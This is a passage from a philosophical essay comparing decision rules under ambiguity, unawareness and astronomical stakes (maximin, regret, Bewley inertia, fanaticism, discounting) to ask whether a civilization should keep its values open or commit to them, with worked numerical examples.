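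Suppose that experts on the valley agree only that the chance of nature being worth 12 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The government can still learn the truth by waiting, as in the original example. Different rules then give different answers:

| Rule | Build now | Wait and learn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, using a probability of 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | Wait |
| Highest expected value under the least favorable probability | 7.0 | 6.4 | Build |
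| Best result in the worst case (maximin) | 7 | 5 | Build |
| Smallest possible regret | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| Change course only if that is better under every probability | 7.0 | 6.4 to 9.2 | Leave the valley alone |

The second rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from weaker conditions than Savage's. Regret is the gap between what the government gets and the most it could have got with hindsight. The last rule comes from Truman Bewley, who allows people to have no preference between some alternatives. When they have none, they keep to the status quo, which here happens to be the open choice.

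Two of the most cautious rules here favor building at once, although people often assume that caution favors keeping options open. Building is safe in this example because its result is certain. If development might be worth only 1 in the later period instead of 5, the second rule would favor waiting by 3.2 to 3.0. So a cautious rule favors whichever alternative has the better worst case. For a civilization, both worst cases look terrible. An open civilization could end in a permanent tyranny, and one that committed to its best present values could be committing to an atrocity it hadn't recognized.

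A precautionary rule that forbids an action until someone proves it won't cause irreversible harm has the same problem, because both choices risk irreversible harm. Summers and Zeckhauser also conclude in *Policymaking for posterity* (2008) that when people can learn, greater uncertainty about climate damage may justify either more or less action now.

Disagreement about values creates a further problem. Heal and Millner don't consider it uncertainty. They cite estimates of the social cost of a ton of carbon of around $20 or less from William Nordhaus and over $200 from Nicholas Stern, which differ largely because the two disagree about how much weight to give future people. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can handle many sets of probabilities, but it still uses a single measure of how good each outcome is, and people disagree about that measure when the choice is about values.

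Ambiguity therefore does not settle the argument. An advocate of openness has to defend a rule for choosing under ambiguity as well as the claim that people will learn, and an advocate of commitment has to do the same.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All the rules so far assume that people can at least list what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't make such a list, because many of the futures that matter most haven't occurred to anyone. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science.

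DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that unknown good effects and unknown bad effects cancel out. There are reasons to expect both neglected harms and neglected benefits, but nobody has grounds for thinking that they balance exactly. The unknown effects should therefore be given a wide range of values instead of zero.

In the valley example, waiting was 0.8 better than building. Suppose possibilities that nobody has considered could shift that difference by anything from −3 to +3. The true advantage of waiting then lies between −2.2 and 3.8, so the government can't tell which plan is better. If someone finds a further benefit of waiting worth 0.5, the range becomes −1.7 to 4.3, which still includes both positive and negative values, so a small improvement in the known case for a plan doesn't settle which plan is better.

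DiGiovanni doesn't think that keeping options open for later people, who will be aware of more, escapes the problem of unknown effects. The case for doing so assumes that giving later people more options makes the future better overall, and that a particular measure gives them more options. Unknown effects cast doubt on both assumptions. A campaign to keep AI systems open to correction might, for example, slow down careful developers and help reckless ones. Even saving money for later could set an example that leads others to neglect an urgent problem. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, says that readers who think saving resources until things are clearer is justified without arbitrary guesses about unknown effects should do that instead of supporting more popular projects.

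A different reply is based on the argument from uncertain future preferences. People should prefer small reversible steps, even if they can't assign probabilities or list all the options that might appear. They can limit what they lose by trying something new on a small scale, with a time limit and a way out, but they can't limit the loss in the same way if they rule out something they would later have wanted.

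This reply works only for losses that stay within the trial. A village can stop an experiment after five years, but it can't take back the ideas that visitors took home. DiGiovanni's impartial altruist has to count whatever those ideas lead to over the next million years. The argument for reversible steps was meant for people looking after their own future selves and those they care about, who have much less to predict and can reasonably act on what they know.

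Critics of the argument from unawareness ask how to distinguish choices that people understand well enough from those they don't. DiGiovanni recognizes a version of this problem, but thinks that people don't understand choices about the good of everyone, forever, well enough. If he is right, an impartial altruist can't say whether keeping values open is better than fixing them. But his argument doesn't favor fixing them, because that also requires a judgment about the whole future.

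### Stakes that outweigh any present cost

If the future is large enough, even a tiny chance of improving it can outweigh everything at stake today. Suppose that keeping values open would cost as much as the lives of all 8 billion people now alive, and that a better set of values would add one unit of worth, equal to one present life, for each future person. The cost is then worth paying if openness raises the chance of those better values by at least:

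| People still to come | Improvement in the chance needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 8 in 100 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ (as in MacAskill's thesis) | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 125 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 125 trillion |

With the largest of these numbers, any realistic sacrifice would be justified. Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point, and philosophers call the willingness to act on such tiny chances fanaticism.

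One response is to limit how much any outcome can count. The earlier comparison with AI did this by scoring every future from 0 to 100, apart from those worse than emptiness. If the possible futures are worth 0 and 100, losing one point is worth accepting only if it raises the probability of the better future by at least one percentage point. Summers and Zeckhauser similarly deny that even human extinction should be assigned infinite negative utility. They want to give distant generations substantial weight, but insist that a small loss to each of infinitely many generations shouldn't count as an infinite loss.

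Discounting the future achieves this, but Summers and Zeckhauser give an example that makes it look wrong. One comet has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying all sentient life in 100 years, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so in 400 years. The only available missile can deflect just one of them. They would aim at the second comet, and expect most readers to agree. But someone who discounts the loss by more than about 0.8 percent a year has to aim at the first.

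Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. But suppose a thousand separate measures would each improve the odds of a good future by 1 in 2 million. People who ignore any chance below 1 in a million would reject every one, although all thousand together would improve the odds by about 1 in 2,000.

The future may also not be so large. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years. With ten billion people per century, that makes 10¹¹ people, the number in the first row of the table. The enormous numbers are possible only if the yearly risk falls close to zero and stays there.

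Even if we accept the enormous numbers, they don't give us a reason to prefer openness to commitment. Keeping values open may slightly raise the chance that humanity finds better ones, but it may also slightly raise the chance that a tyrant or an indifferent AI takes over for good. When the future is so large, a difference of 1 in a million in the odds of an excellent outcome is an overwhelming reason to choose the option with the better odds, whatever we sacrifice in the present, but we can't tell from the size of the future whether that option is openness or commitment.
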